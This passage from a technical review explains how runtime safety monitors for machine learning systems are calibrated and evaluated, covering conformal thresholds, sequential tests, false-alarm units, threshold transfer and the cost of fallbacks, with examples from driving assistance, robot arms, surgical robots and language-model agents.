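With 19 unsafe cases, the threshold for a 5% target miss probability is the lowest score among them. With 18, even that threshold allows a miss probability of 1/19, or 5.3%, so the monitor can meet the target only by always raising the alarm. A 1% target requires at least 99 unsafe cases, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves a related limit that also covers monitors with some randomness in when they raise an alarm. With $n$ unsafe cases and a target miss rate of $\varepsilon$, the false-alarm rate is at least $1-(n+1)\varepsilon$. With nine cases and a 5% target, at least half of all safe outputs must set off an alarm. The proof applies to monitors that use only the order of the scores, and Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit holds for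 all other monitors.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Luo and colleagues give the example of a calibration set with one short excerpt from each of many drives. A car in use produces many correlated excerpts from the same drive, but each excerpt on its own is still exchangeable with the calibration set. Every unsafe excerpt then has at most a 5% chance of going unnoticed, although the misses may come in clusters. This clustering matters little to a driver who will face one such situation in a lifetime, but it matters more to a fleet operator.

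The guarantee also holds if unsafe cases become more or less common, because the calculation uses only unsafe cases. It fails if the unsafe cases themselves change, for instance if the designer calibrates the monitor on daytime driving and the car drives at night.

### Warning systems for drivers and robot arms

Luo and colleagues built two warning systems on this principle, one of them for drivers. In that system, a program predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go, and the monitor computes their predicted distance, counting vehicles ahead as closer than those to the side. A situation is unsafe if the real distance later falls below a set limit. The researchers used 952 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, which gave them 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within its bound, and the average false-alarm rate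 was well below 1%.

The other system warns that a robot arm will fail to pick up an object. Its score is a neural network's predicted probability of success. With a 10% miss target, it missed 10% of the failures and raised false alarms on 4% of the successful grasps. Lowering the target to 5% reduced the misses to 5% but increased the false alarms to 11%.

The researchers then gradually replaced the robot arm's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound throughout, even when the score was entirely random, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. With a random score, a monitor has to flag 95% of all cases to miss only 5% of the unsafe ones. A guaranteed miss rate therefore doesn't show that a monitor can tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

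### On average, or with high confidence

The 5% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The threshold from any one set has its own miss rate, which can be higher or lower. If the 99 unsafe cases are independent, there is a 44% chance that this miss rate is above 5%, and a 9% chance that it is above 8%. To be 95% confident that this particular monitor misses no more than 5%, the designer has to use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. The average miss rate then falls to 2%, but the monitor raises more false alarms.

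Luo and colleagues' results on a second set of driving data, with about 50 unsafe calibration cases, show the same variation. At a target of 6%, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 between random divisions, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. They call this variance very low and take it as a sign that misses do not cluster. It is close to what chance alone would produce, so it does suggest that clustering was weak. But with this much spread, a designer who calibrates once and aims for 6% could easily end up with 10%.

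Luo and colleagues say their method needs far fewer unsafe cases than conventional statistics, about 30 for a 5% target. Their comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 600 cases for 95% confidence even if the monitor caught all of them. The exact binomial calculation requires only 59, with the threshold set at the lowest of their scores. Most of the difference therefore arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, and the rest because their method's guarantee holds only on average.

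Schirmer and colleagues tried both kinds of guarantee on language models, under the name of risk control. They calibrated on safe outputs, which limits false alarms, though they note that the same method can limit misses instead. For the average guarantee, the designer picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the false-alarm rate on $n$ safe calibration outputs. With 99 outputs and a 5% limit, the threshold may set off at most four alarms. For the high-confidence guarantee, the designer computes an upper bound on the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold and picks the most sensitive one whose bound is within the limit.

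The researchers tested these monitors on step-by-step mathematics solutions from two models, one that solved 90% of the problems and one that solved 26%, and on two collections of harmful conversations. False-alarm rates stayed within their limits in every test. On the mathematics problems, the high-confidence version detected fewer wrong solutions than the average version, as expected from its stricter threshold. On the conversations, the false-alarm guarantee was the same for both collections, but detection depended mainly on the score. The detection rate was close to 100% for the collection scored by a specially trained model and below 80% for the one scored by a general-purpose model.

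### Many checks in one run

A monitor may check a language model's answer at each step, or a robot's camera images several times a second, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a run of 100 checks has a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language model agents that plan machine maintenance, found that thresholds met their false-alarm target when calibrated on whole machine histories, but not when calibrated on separate time windows. In simulations with whole-history calibration and a 5% limit, the monitor flagged between 2.1% and 3.4% of a healthy machine's windows on average, as long as the calibration machines came from the same population as the monitored ones.

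The usual remedy is to treat the whole run as one case and use its highest score. Huang, Cai and colleagues did this in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) for a surgical robot that learns from human demonstrations. Their monitor scores how far each new camera image departs from what normally follows the robot's last few movements. They recorded successful runs, took the highest score from each, and applied the conformal rule to those scores, counting down from the highest. With 19 successful runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest score in any of them.

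The researchers tested the monitor on 320 failures. They provoked all but 90 of these, for example by opening the gripper or covering the lens with simulated blood; the rest occurred naturally. Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the main version detected 95.6% of failures with 2.5% false alarms. Four versions trained from different random starting points detected 93.4% on average, with 4.7% false alarms. The researchers guarantee the 5% limit on false alarms for each camera separately, so if the robot stops when either of two cameras raises an alarm, the combined limit is 10%.

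Omitting the conformal correction weakens the false-alarm guarantee when there are few successful runs for calibration. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the plain quantile of its calibration scores and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With 20 calibration runs and a 5% limit, the corrected rule sets the threshold at the highest score and allows 4.8% false alarms. The plain 95% quantile is the second-highest score, which a new successful run has a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of exceeding.

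*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a single threshold for the whole run, but some phases of a task normally produce higher scores than others. Suppose that in successful runs the score averages 0.2 while the arm moves and 0.6 while it grips. A constant threshold of 0.75 would not flag a score of 0.5 during the movement, even though that score is very unusual in that phase. A time-varying threshold adds a margin to the average score at each moment. With a margin of 0.15, the threshold would be 0.35 during the movement and 0.75 during the grip.

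The designer has to set the margin for the run as a whole. For each successful calibration run, the designer finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds the average at any moment, then applies the conformal rule to these amounts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* also tried a simpler version that sets the margin separately at each moment, which made the monitor more sensitive but increased false alarms. The designer also has to choose how to measure progress through a run, since one robot may reach the grip after three seconds and another after five. *ReAP* (2026) compares thresholds indexed by elapsed time, by the fraction of the run completed, and by stage.

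*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used time-varying thresholds for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, with false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25% per run. On tasks absent from the monitor's training, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) was 83% and 89% for two robot models on one set of simulated tasks, and 71% for a third model on another set. If a fifth of the successful runs set off an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 71% means that the monitor caught about 63% of the failures. A stricter limit on false alarms also delayed correct alarms.

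### Tests that can stop at any moment

Sequential tests are another way to limit false alarms over a whole run. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that repeating an ordinary statistical test after every observation, and stopping as soon as the result looks significant, produces too many false alarms. A sequential test remains valid no matter how often the result is checked.

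To limit the chance of a false alarm to $\alpha$, the alarm threshold is set at $1/\alpha$. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that something is wrong with the system. If nothing is wrong, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's average holdings can never exceed one coin. At most one gambler in 20 can then ever reach 20 coins, because otherwise the average would be higher. A monitor that raises an alarm when the holdings reach 20 coins therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire run. This result is called Ville's inequality.

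Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bet against a robot's safety certificate. The certificate is a function $B$ of the robot's state that is at least 1 wherever the robot is unsafe and that should not rise on average as the robot moves. If it is valid, its starting value is an upper bound on the probability that the robot ever becomes unsafe. However, a certificate learned from data may be wrong, or may become wrong when conditions change. The monitor updates its holdings $M$ after each step:

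$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,[B_{t+1} - B_t]\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier steps and grows when $B$ has recently been rising. Isolated jumps have little lasting effect, but if the holdings grow by 10% at every step, they reach 20 after 32 steps.

With a valid certificate, a 5% limit and runs of 400 steps, the highest false-alarm rate among 1,000 starting positions was 0.9%. The method needs no calibration runs, but the difference between 0.9% and 5% suggests it could have been more sensitive without exceeding the limit.

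Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm threshold over time. The threshold for a "patient" monitor falls gradually from holdings of about 1,090 at the start of the run to 20 at the end, so that brief early disturbances do not stop the robot. Its false-alarm limit is still 5%. The threshold for an "impatient" monitor rises from about 7 to 20. This monitor detects problems sooner, but its false-alarm limit is 13.6%.

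The impatient version was tested on a robot arm controlled by a learned model, in 180 runs with deliberate faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs. When each alarm triggered a protective stop, the arm left in 19 runs with the impatient version, 40 with the constant boundary and 65 with the patient one. The impatient version raised no alarms in fault-free runs. In most of its remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The impatient version prevented the most failures but had the weakest guarantee, because its false-alarm limit for these runs had risen from 10% to about 27%.

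In these tests, an alarm is false if the certificate is valid when the alarm is raised, whether or not the robot is safe. One simulation included a disturbance that made the certificate invalid but never drove the system into the unsafe region. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs. These alarms were correct by the test's definition, but an operator would call all of them false.

The 5% limit also applies to each run separately, so a robot that performs 100 runs a day may have five false alarms a day without exceeding it. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, the designer can divide the 5% equally among them, which leaves a limit of 0.05% per run. This raises the alarm boundary from 20 to 2,000 and makes real problems harder to detect.

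*E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to language model agents. The test measures how much more likely the scores so far would be if the final answer were wrong than if it were right. Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of it with their simple thresholds on the mathematics problems. The sequential tests detected more of the wrong solutions, but considerably later than the simple thresholds, which flagged them about halfway through. One version of the sequential test also exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings for the weaker model. The test relies on estimates, made from data, of how scores are distributed at each step. Errors in these estimates may explain the excess, since Ville's inequality applies only if the bets are fair.

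### How many outputs must be withheld?

If a classifier gets 10% of its inputs wrong, a monitor must withhold at least 8% of all outputs to reduce this to 2%. Any outputs it withholds beyond that minimum are false alarms. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) measures how close monitors come to the minimum on 31 tabular and four image data sets. The monitor uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, and computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure. A second classifier, trained on the errors that other classifiers made on other data sets, determines from these measures whether to withhold the output. This procedure does not fix the rate of missed errors or the rate of false alarms in advance.

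The monitor worked best on a simple classifier that detects network attacks and gets 22.63% of its inputs wrong. The monitor withheld 22.64% of the outputs, and no errors remained. For an older neural network that recognises dishes in photographs, wrong outputs fell from 16.69% to 3.28% of all images, so the monitor must have withheld at least 13.4%. It removed at least half of the errors made by classifiers trained without labels, but only a small part of those on photographs of flowers and of facial expressions.

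For another classifier of network traffic, the monitor withheld about as many outputs as the classifier made errors, but many errors still got through. The number of correct outputs withheld must therefore have been about equal to the number of errors missed.

The perfect result on network attacks deserves some caution. In the monitor for tabular data, about 87% of the decision weight goes to measures of agreement with other classifiers, some of them much stronger than the one being monitored. If the stronger classifiers make almost no errors on this data set, the designer could use one of them instead of the weak one. Running these other classifiers is also slow, and the monitored classifiers took four to five times as long as the unmonitored ones.

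The share of inputs a monitor rejects depends heavily on the task, even when the error limit is the same. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) used conformal calibration to list all the plausible labels for an input. The monitor raised an alarm and rejected the input if the list had more than one label. The error limit caps how often the right label is missing from the list. For one image of a left-turn sign, a limit of 0.2% left four plausible signs, a limit of 1% left two, and a limit of 2% left only the right one. Over all the traffic signs, the monitor rejected 3.5% of the images at a 1% limit. For a wall-following robot, with the same kind of score, it rejected 63% of the inputs at a 1% limit and 51% at a 2% limit. The underlying networks were right 96.5% of the time on signs and 86.8% of the time on the robot's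 sensor readings.

### Why seldom both

Conformal calibration on safe cases limits false alarms, and calibration on unsafe cases limits misses. Each calculation produces a threshold, and the two thresholds usually differ. A monitor with a single threshold can satisfy both limits only if few safe and unsafe scores overlap. The bell curves from the traffic sign example show how the free error grows as the curves move closer together:

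| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Misses if false alarms are fixed at 5% | False alarms if misses are fixed at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 0 (random score) | 95% | 95% |

The two columns agree because the curves have the same width. Both errors can be at or below 5% only if the distance between the curves is at least 3.3. More calibration data would make the thresholds more precise but would not increase that distance.

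*Mondrian* conformal prediction, which Luo and colleagues adapted for their warning systems, can satisfy both limits by allowing a third answer. The monitor calibrates one threshold on unsafe cases and another on safe ones. It accepts outputs that score below both, rejects those above both, and marks those in between as undecided. At a distance of 2, both error rates would be 5%, but 31% of safe outputs and 31% of unsafe ones would be undecided. The third answer is useful if the system can take a second photograph or run a slower model. If it has to treat every undecided output as an alarm, the false-alarm rate returns to 36%.

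Most designers have to choose between guaranteeing few false alarms and guaranteeing few misses. The robot monitors of Huang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues guarantee few false alarms, although a miss during surgery could be far worse than an unnecessary pause. One reason is that successful runs are easier to collect. A better reason is that exchangeability is plausible for successful runs, which tend to resemble each other, while the next failure may be of a kind that nobody has recorded. For example, a miss guarantee calibrated on dropped needles does not cover a frozen camera. Where the important failures are known and recur, as with vehicles that come too close, Luo and colleagues show that a few dozen examples are enough to guarantee a low miss rate on average.

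Some monitors keep adjusting the threshold during operation so that the share of alarms stays on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this limits false alarms even when conditions change in arbitrary ways, but also hides slow faults. If a sensor degrades gradually, its scores rise and the threshold rises with them, so the monitor misses the fault while the alarm rate stays exactly on target.

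## Does the promised false-alarm rate hold in operation?

A monitor that checks ten camera images a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it wrongly flags 360 images an hour, even though 1% sounds low. A designer who promises a false-alarm rate therefore has to say what it is a percentage of. Even with a sensible unit, the rate in operation often differs from the calibrated one, because the tasks, the conditions or the monitored system have changed.

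### Frames, events and hours

False frames tend to come in runs, since whatever confuses the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. An event is one unbroken run of alarm frames. An episode is a longer stretch, such as a trip or one attempt at a robot task. Suppose the 360 false frames come in runs of 12, and each run falls in a different half-minute of the hour:

| Unit | False alarms in one hour | Rate |
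|---|---|---|
| Frame | 360 of 36,000 frames | 1% |
| Event | 30 runs of frames | 30 per hour |
| Half-minute episode | 30 of 120 episodes | 25% |

A supplier who advertises 1% and a driver who complains of an alarm every two minutes may be talking about the same monitor.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied cars with assisted steering and speed control that were closing on a vehicle ahead. Their model predicted whether the assistance would disengage, which happened most often because the driver braked. It produced a probability for each quarter-second, over windows of up to three seconds. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms per quarter-second, the rate for new drivers was 5.3%, but 10.0% of the windows contained a false alarm.

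Windows averaged about nine quarter-seconds. If the false alarms had been independent, nearly 40% of windows would have contained one, so they must have been strongly clustered. Wang and Zhou also set a threshold on the highest value in each window, which is the whole-run approach that conformal calibration uses for robots. The share of windows with a false alarm then fell to 5.3%, and the share of the 308 disengagements detected fell from 57% to 48%.

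Neither figure is a rate per hour, because the researchers sampled particular situations rather than continuous driving. If a car closes on another vehicle 20 times an hour, false alarms in 5.3% of windows mean about one false alarm an hour. In heavy traffic, with 200 such situations an hour, they mean more than ten.

### Filtering out brief alarms

The usual first remedy for false alarms is to smooth the alarm over time. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for situations that human drivers understand easily but programmers find hard to write rules for, such as a stopped school bus or an approaching ambulance. In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, at ten frames a second, the monitor wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames, or about 1,490. With a filter, it wrongly flagged 0.98%, or about 176.

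The filter uses two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. The alarm starts when the score crosses the first threshold and ends only when the score has moved back past the second, which is well on the safe side. The gap between the thresholds keeps the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the score hovers around one of them.

At 0.98%, the monitor would still wrongly flag about 350 frames an hour, almost the same number as in the opening example. These frames could form one long alarm or hundreds of short ones, and Cheng and colleagues don't report which.

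They also don't report how much the filter increases misses or delay, although it must increase at least one of them. Under the two-threshold rule, every frame beyond the starting threshold counts as an alarm, and so do some frames between the two thresholds. The filter can therefore reduce the number of alarm frames only if its starting threshold is stricter than the single threshold it replaced. A stricter starting threshold will delay some true alarms and may miss others.

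The delay is easier to calculate for a simpler filter, which requires an alarm to persist for a set number of frames. Requiring three frames in a row delays every alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. If false frames were independent, this would eliminate nearly all of them. But if they come in runs of 12, as in the example, all 30 false events pass the filter. To remove them, the designer has to require 13 frames, and the car then travels 33 metres before the alarm sounds.

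### What monitors detect at low false-alarm rates

Detection rates look much less impressive when researchers count events per minute or per hour. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) monitored four planners, neural networks that turn camera images into a path for the car. Their monitor predicts whether the planned path will come within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. They tested it on 50 minutes of recorded driving, in which the planned paths produced a new conflict of this kind every 26 to 45 seconds. These conflicts existed only in the plans, because the car had followed a human driver's path. An alarm counted as false if no conflict occurred during it or in the three seconds after it.

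With one false alarm every two minutes, the better monitor detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of the conflicts, depending on the planner. Detection rose to between 70.9% and 83.9% with one false alarm every 30 seconds, but drivers would not tolerate either false-alarm rate for long.

Xiong and colleagues could not measure detection at one false alarm an hour, because they had less than an hour of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 50 minutes, the rule of 3 puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate at 3.6 an hour. Showing that the rate is at most one an hour, at the same confidence, takes three hours without a false alarm, or longer if any occur.

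The same monitor looked far better in a simulator, where making the car brake to a standstill at each alarm cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 63.9% to 23.7%. However, every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily on an ordinary road.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had enough data to use an hourly limit on false alarms. Its benchmark contains 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people in cars with driver assistance, and one task is to predict whether the driver will take over within three seconds. At one false alarm per hour, the best model caught 28% of takeovers and 7% of the opposite changes, in which the driver switches the assistance on.

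Even the 28% overstates how much advance warning the model gives, because a driver often has a foot on the brake before the assistance switches off, and the model's inputs included the pedal signal. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second version of the task without the pedal and steering inputs, ending each observation at least a second before the driver's first action. In this version, no model caught more than 2% of takeovers at one false alarm per hour. Longer observation windows and larger models barely improved the underlying predictions, so the remaining signals probably contain little advance warning.

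Takeovers are not classifier errors, and many have harmless reasons such as a planned turn, so a monitor for classifier errors might do better or worse. The benchmark does show how a strict hourly limit on false alarms affects a detector of rare events. Its drivers took over about 11 times an hour, so if the test drives were typical, a model that catches 28% of takeovers raises about three correct alarms for each false one. Most of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss most takeovers.

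Wang and colleagues also checked a predictor already in use. Openpilot, software that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, predicts its own disengagements, and they recovered these predictions for five of the test drives. They compared average precision, the share of alarms that are true, averaged over all levels of detection. Openpilot's predictor scored 29%, compared with 77% for a simple model trained on the benchmark and 12% for random guessing. This comparison used the easier version of the task, with the driver's inputs visible.

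### Thresholds that do not transfer

The calibration methods of the previous section guarantee a false-alarm rate only for cases that resemble the calibration set. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, whose simulated robot arms appeared at the start, set the thresholds of several monitors to give 5% false alarms on successful runs, and then measured the rate on other runs:

| Monitor | Rate on new runs |
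|---|---|
| Learned from the robot model's internal values | 26.5% |
| Time since the arm last made progress, first robot model | 7.25% |
| Time since the arm last made progress, second robot model | 7.04% |
| Disagreement between several sampled actions | 2.3% |

The first figure is an average over three versions of the monitor, which the researchers tested on tasks it was not trained on. They tested the other monitors only on new runs of familiar tasks, so the table does not prove that simple monitors transfer better. It does suggest that a threshold can be roughly right for new runs of a known task but far off for a new task.

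*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the alarm threshold during operation. After each run, the monitor receives a record of whether the robot succeeded. Only a successful run can contain a false alarm, so the threshold changes only after successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rises by 0.045 if the run set off an alarm and falls by 0.005 if it did not. The rises and falls cancel out when one successful run in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target rate.

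Simulated tests of the adaptive monitor varied the lighting, camera position, object colour and robot wear, without giving the monitor any information about these changes. Over six sets of tasks, its false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, while the rate for an existing monitor with fixed limits ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. But when the light and the objects changed together, the adaptive monitor's rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The robot then failed in 45% to 78% of its runs, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 13 to 33 successes that could be used to adjust the threshold.

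This result does not violate the method's mathematical guarantee. After $N$ successful runs, the overall false-alarm rate lies within $21/N$ of the target, whatever the conditions. That margin is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, so a rate of 31% after 100 successes is still within the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the total since the start, so a long period with few false alarms can offset a week with many.

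The method depends on ignoring failed runs when it adjusts the threshold. When Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold move after every run in one set of tasks, false alarms dropped to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures, down from 94%. This happened because the rule pushed the share of all runs with an alarm towards 10%. If a third of runs fail, a monitor that flags 10% of all runs can catch at most 30% of the failures, even if it never raises a false alarm.

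The better rule requires someone to report the outcome of every run. In the tests, alarms never interrupted the robot, so the outcome was always known. If the robot stops at each alarm, no one can tell whether the run would have succeeded, and so whether the alarm was false. An operator could let the robot finish some flagged runs, but only where a failure would do no serious harm.

Moving the threshold also doesn't help if the score stops separating failing runs from successful ones. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task or the version of the robot's control model changed without warning. Before a change, a failing run had a 62% chance of scoring higher than a successful run of the same task. Afterwards the chance was 54%, and random scores would give 50%. Refitting the last layer of the monitor's network after each run raised this to 66%,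 but on the original task the refitted monitor did worse than the unchanged one, at 56%. They give no false-alarm rate for the real arms because they had only five calibration runs for each change, and a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least nine successful ones.

### Retraining the monitored system

Developers often retrain machine learning systems, and usually hope that a separate safety monitor will remain as good as it was. If it does, they could measure the fraction of dangers it misses once, then multiply that by how often each retrained system gets into danger to estimate the accident rate. For example, if retraining halves how often the system gets into danger and the monitor still averts three quarters of the dangers, there should be half as many accidents.

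Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this assumption on a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a monitor without machine learning used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of its training and ran each version through 2,400 trips, with and without the monitor. The following results compare the second version with the fifth:

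| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version of the network crashed 26% less often than the second when driving on its own, but the complete car crashed 18% more often with the fifth version. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Avoiding those crashes could not by itself have made the car less safe, so unless the difference is due to chance, the fifth version must also have caused more crashes of the kinds that the monitor handles badly.

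If an engineer had measured the share of crashes the monitor prevented with the second version and assumed the same share for the fifth, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over all traffic conditions. The simulation gave 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

False alarms also changed between the first version and the fifth, although the monitor had not been altered. They stayed near 0.5% of frames in normal traffic, but rose from 0.4% to 0.8% in traffic with twice as many vehicles. At the simulator's ten frames a second, this is an increase from about 144 to 288 falsely flagged frames an hour.

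The simulated car drove very poorly, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. They allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so its false alarms could not cause accidents. With real emergency braking, a bolder driving style could trigger more needless stops, and other cars might hit the vehicle from behind. They advise testing the network and the monitor together after every retraining. This takes far more testing than measuring each separately, and it removes much of the appeal of a simple monitor that engineers verify once.

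### Alarms that come too late

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that only 34 of 66 failed runs had a point from which the arm could still recover, either by carrying on or with a scripted recovery move. The last such point typically came at step 64 of 220, but the monitor that measures time since the last progress raised its correct alarms at step 133 on average.

If carrying on was the only option, the last recoverable point was typically step 44. That was about 7 steps after the arm first tried to grasp the object, and about 34 steps before the drop in runs where it later dropped the object. An alarm raised only after a visible mistake is therefore often too late for the run to recover.

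When the robot could only carry on after an alarm, every monitor tested raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs that could be judged. For one of the robot models, an alarm at a random moment would also be too late about 73% of the time, because the runs became hopeless so early. In the main test, the monitor that learned from internal values timed its alarms no better than random.

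Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. Every failed run in the study reached the time limit, so by the end a simple step counter could perfectly distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The progress monitor gave a failing run a higher score than a successful one 97.9% of the time when judged on whole runs, but 63.7% of the time when judged only on the early part of each run.

The researchers also asked how many false alarms would be acceptable if each alarm made the robot stop, reset and start again. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 saves 87 steps, which reduces the penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm adds about 1.24, because the robot has to reset and repeat the task, with the usual risk of failing. One false alarm therefore cancels the benefit of about 14 correct ones.

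In this test, the monitor raised about 14 correct alarms for every 100 successful runs, so it would break even at one false alarm per 100 successful runs, or 1%. Its actual rate was 7.25%. For the second robot model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at only 2.0% to 3.3%, so the 5% target was too high for these tasks whether or not the monitors met it.

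When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise this penalty directly, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery move made the penalty for each alarm much smaller, but for the two main robot models no monitor was clearly better than having none.

These figures depend on a simulation in which a failed run only wastes time. If a failing robot could break the object or injure someone, stopping it early would prevent much more harm, and a higher false-alarm rate would be acceptable. Monitoring is also more worthwhile when failures are common. With deliberately weakened robot models, the learned monitor reduced the total time lost in three of six tests, and the largest reduction came where 34% of runs failed.

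## What does an unnecessary fallback cost?

For the simulated robot arms of the previous section, a false alarm only wasted time. In a car or an aircraft it can also endanger people, because stopping and handing over control have risks of their own. A false-alarm rate measures only how often a system falls back unnecessarily. To find out how much harm or delay each fallback causes, engineers have to follow what happens after the alarm.

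### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. They give the system a safety score $S$ for how safely events unfold after each output, and a mission score $M$ for how much of its job it gets done. Averaged over all cases,

$$\text{safety gain} = \text{average of } (S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

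$$\text{residual hazard} = \text{average of } (S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with monitor}})$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \text{average of } (M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}})$$

Here $S_{\text{perfect}}$ is the safety score with a classifier that never makes a mistake. The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is what remains, so the two add up to the hazard of the classifier without a monitor.

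Computing the scores exactly would require a forecast of everything that follows each output. Dario and colleagues, who tested the runway monitors described earlier, use a simpler version that treats each image on its own and every error as equally dangerous. For $n$ images,

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{errors caught}}{n}, \quad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{errors missed}}{n}, \quad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}$$

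The traffic sign monitor with 180 catches, 20 misses and 490 false alarms in 10,000 signs has a safety gain of 0.018, a residual hazard of 0.002 and an availability cost of 0.049. The availability cost is slightly below the 5% false-alarm rate because it is a share of all signs rather than only those the classifier read correctly.

A monitor can have a positive safety gain without being able to recognise errors, since even random alarms catch some. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. To make the monitors conservative, they set the thresholds to reject 30% of the training images. On test images that included some with altered brightness, the monitor that used the network's internal values had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. These figures imply that it rejected about 23% of the wrong answers and about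 23% of the right ones, so random alarms would have done as well. The other monitor, which used a separate network, rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones.

### A monitor that looked cheap frame by frame

The simplified formulas can badly understate the harm when one alarm has lasting effects. Guerin and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars as a car drives along a city street. The car brakes if a neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera images within a danger zone ahead. A monitor checks the images for low contrast, which may mean fog or a faulty camera, and for objects that appear implausibly from one frame to the next. If it finds either, the car makes an emergency stop.

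The researchers ran 53 simulations of up to 220 frames each, with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. They then scored the monitor by two methods:

| Method | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame by frame: did the monitor detect the network's errors? | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By outcome: did the car hit the pedestrian, and how long did it keep driving? | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

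Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and gave false alarms on less than a tenth of the good frames. It prevented half the accidents, but it also cut the time spent driving by 80%.

The availability cost rose so much because the simulated car never restarted after an emergency stop, so a false alarm near the start of a run made it lose all the remaining frames. The frame scores imply that 8.6% of good frames set off a false alarm. If these alarms were independent, the car would stop after about 12 of its 220 frames on average. The actual loss was smaller, probably because false alarms came in clusters.

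Safety looked worse when measured by outcomes because detecting an error is useful only if the error would have led to an accident. For example, a network may fail to detect a pedestrian on the pavement without endangering anyone.

Some of the lost driving time was justified because the car stopped to avoid an accident. But the monitor prevented an accident in only about 7.5% of the runs, so nearly all of the 80% came from runs in which stopping prevented no accident.

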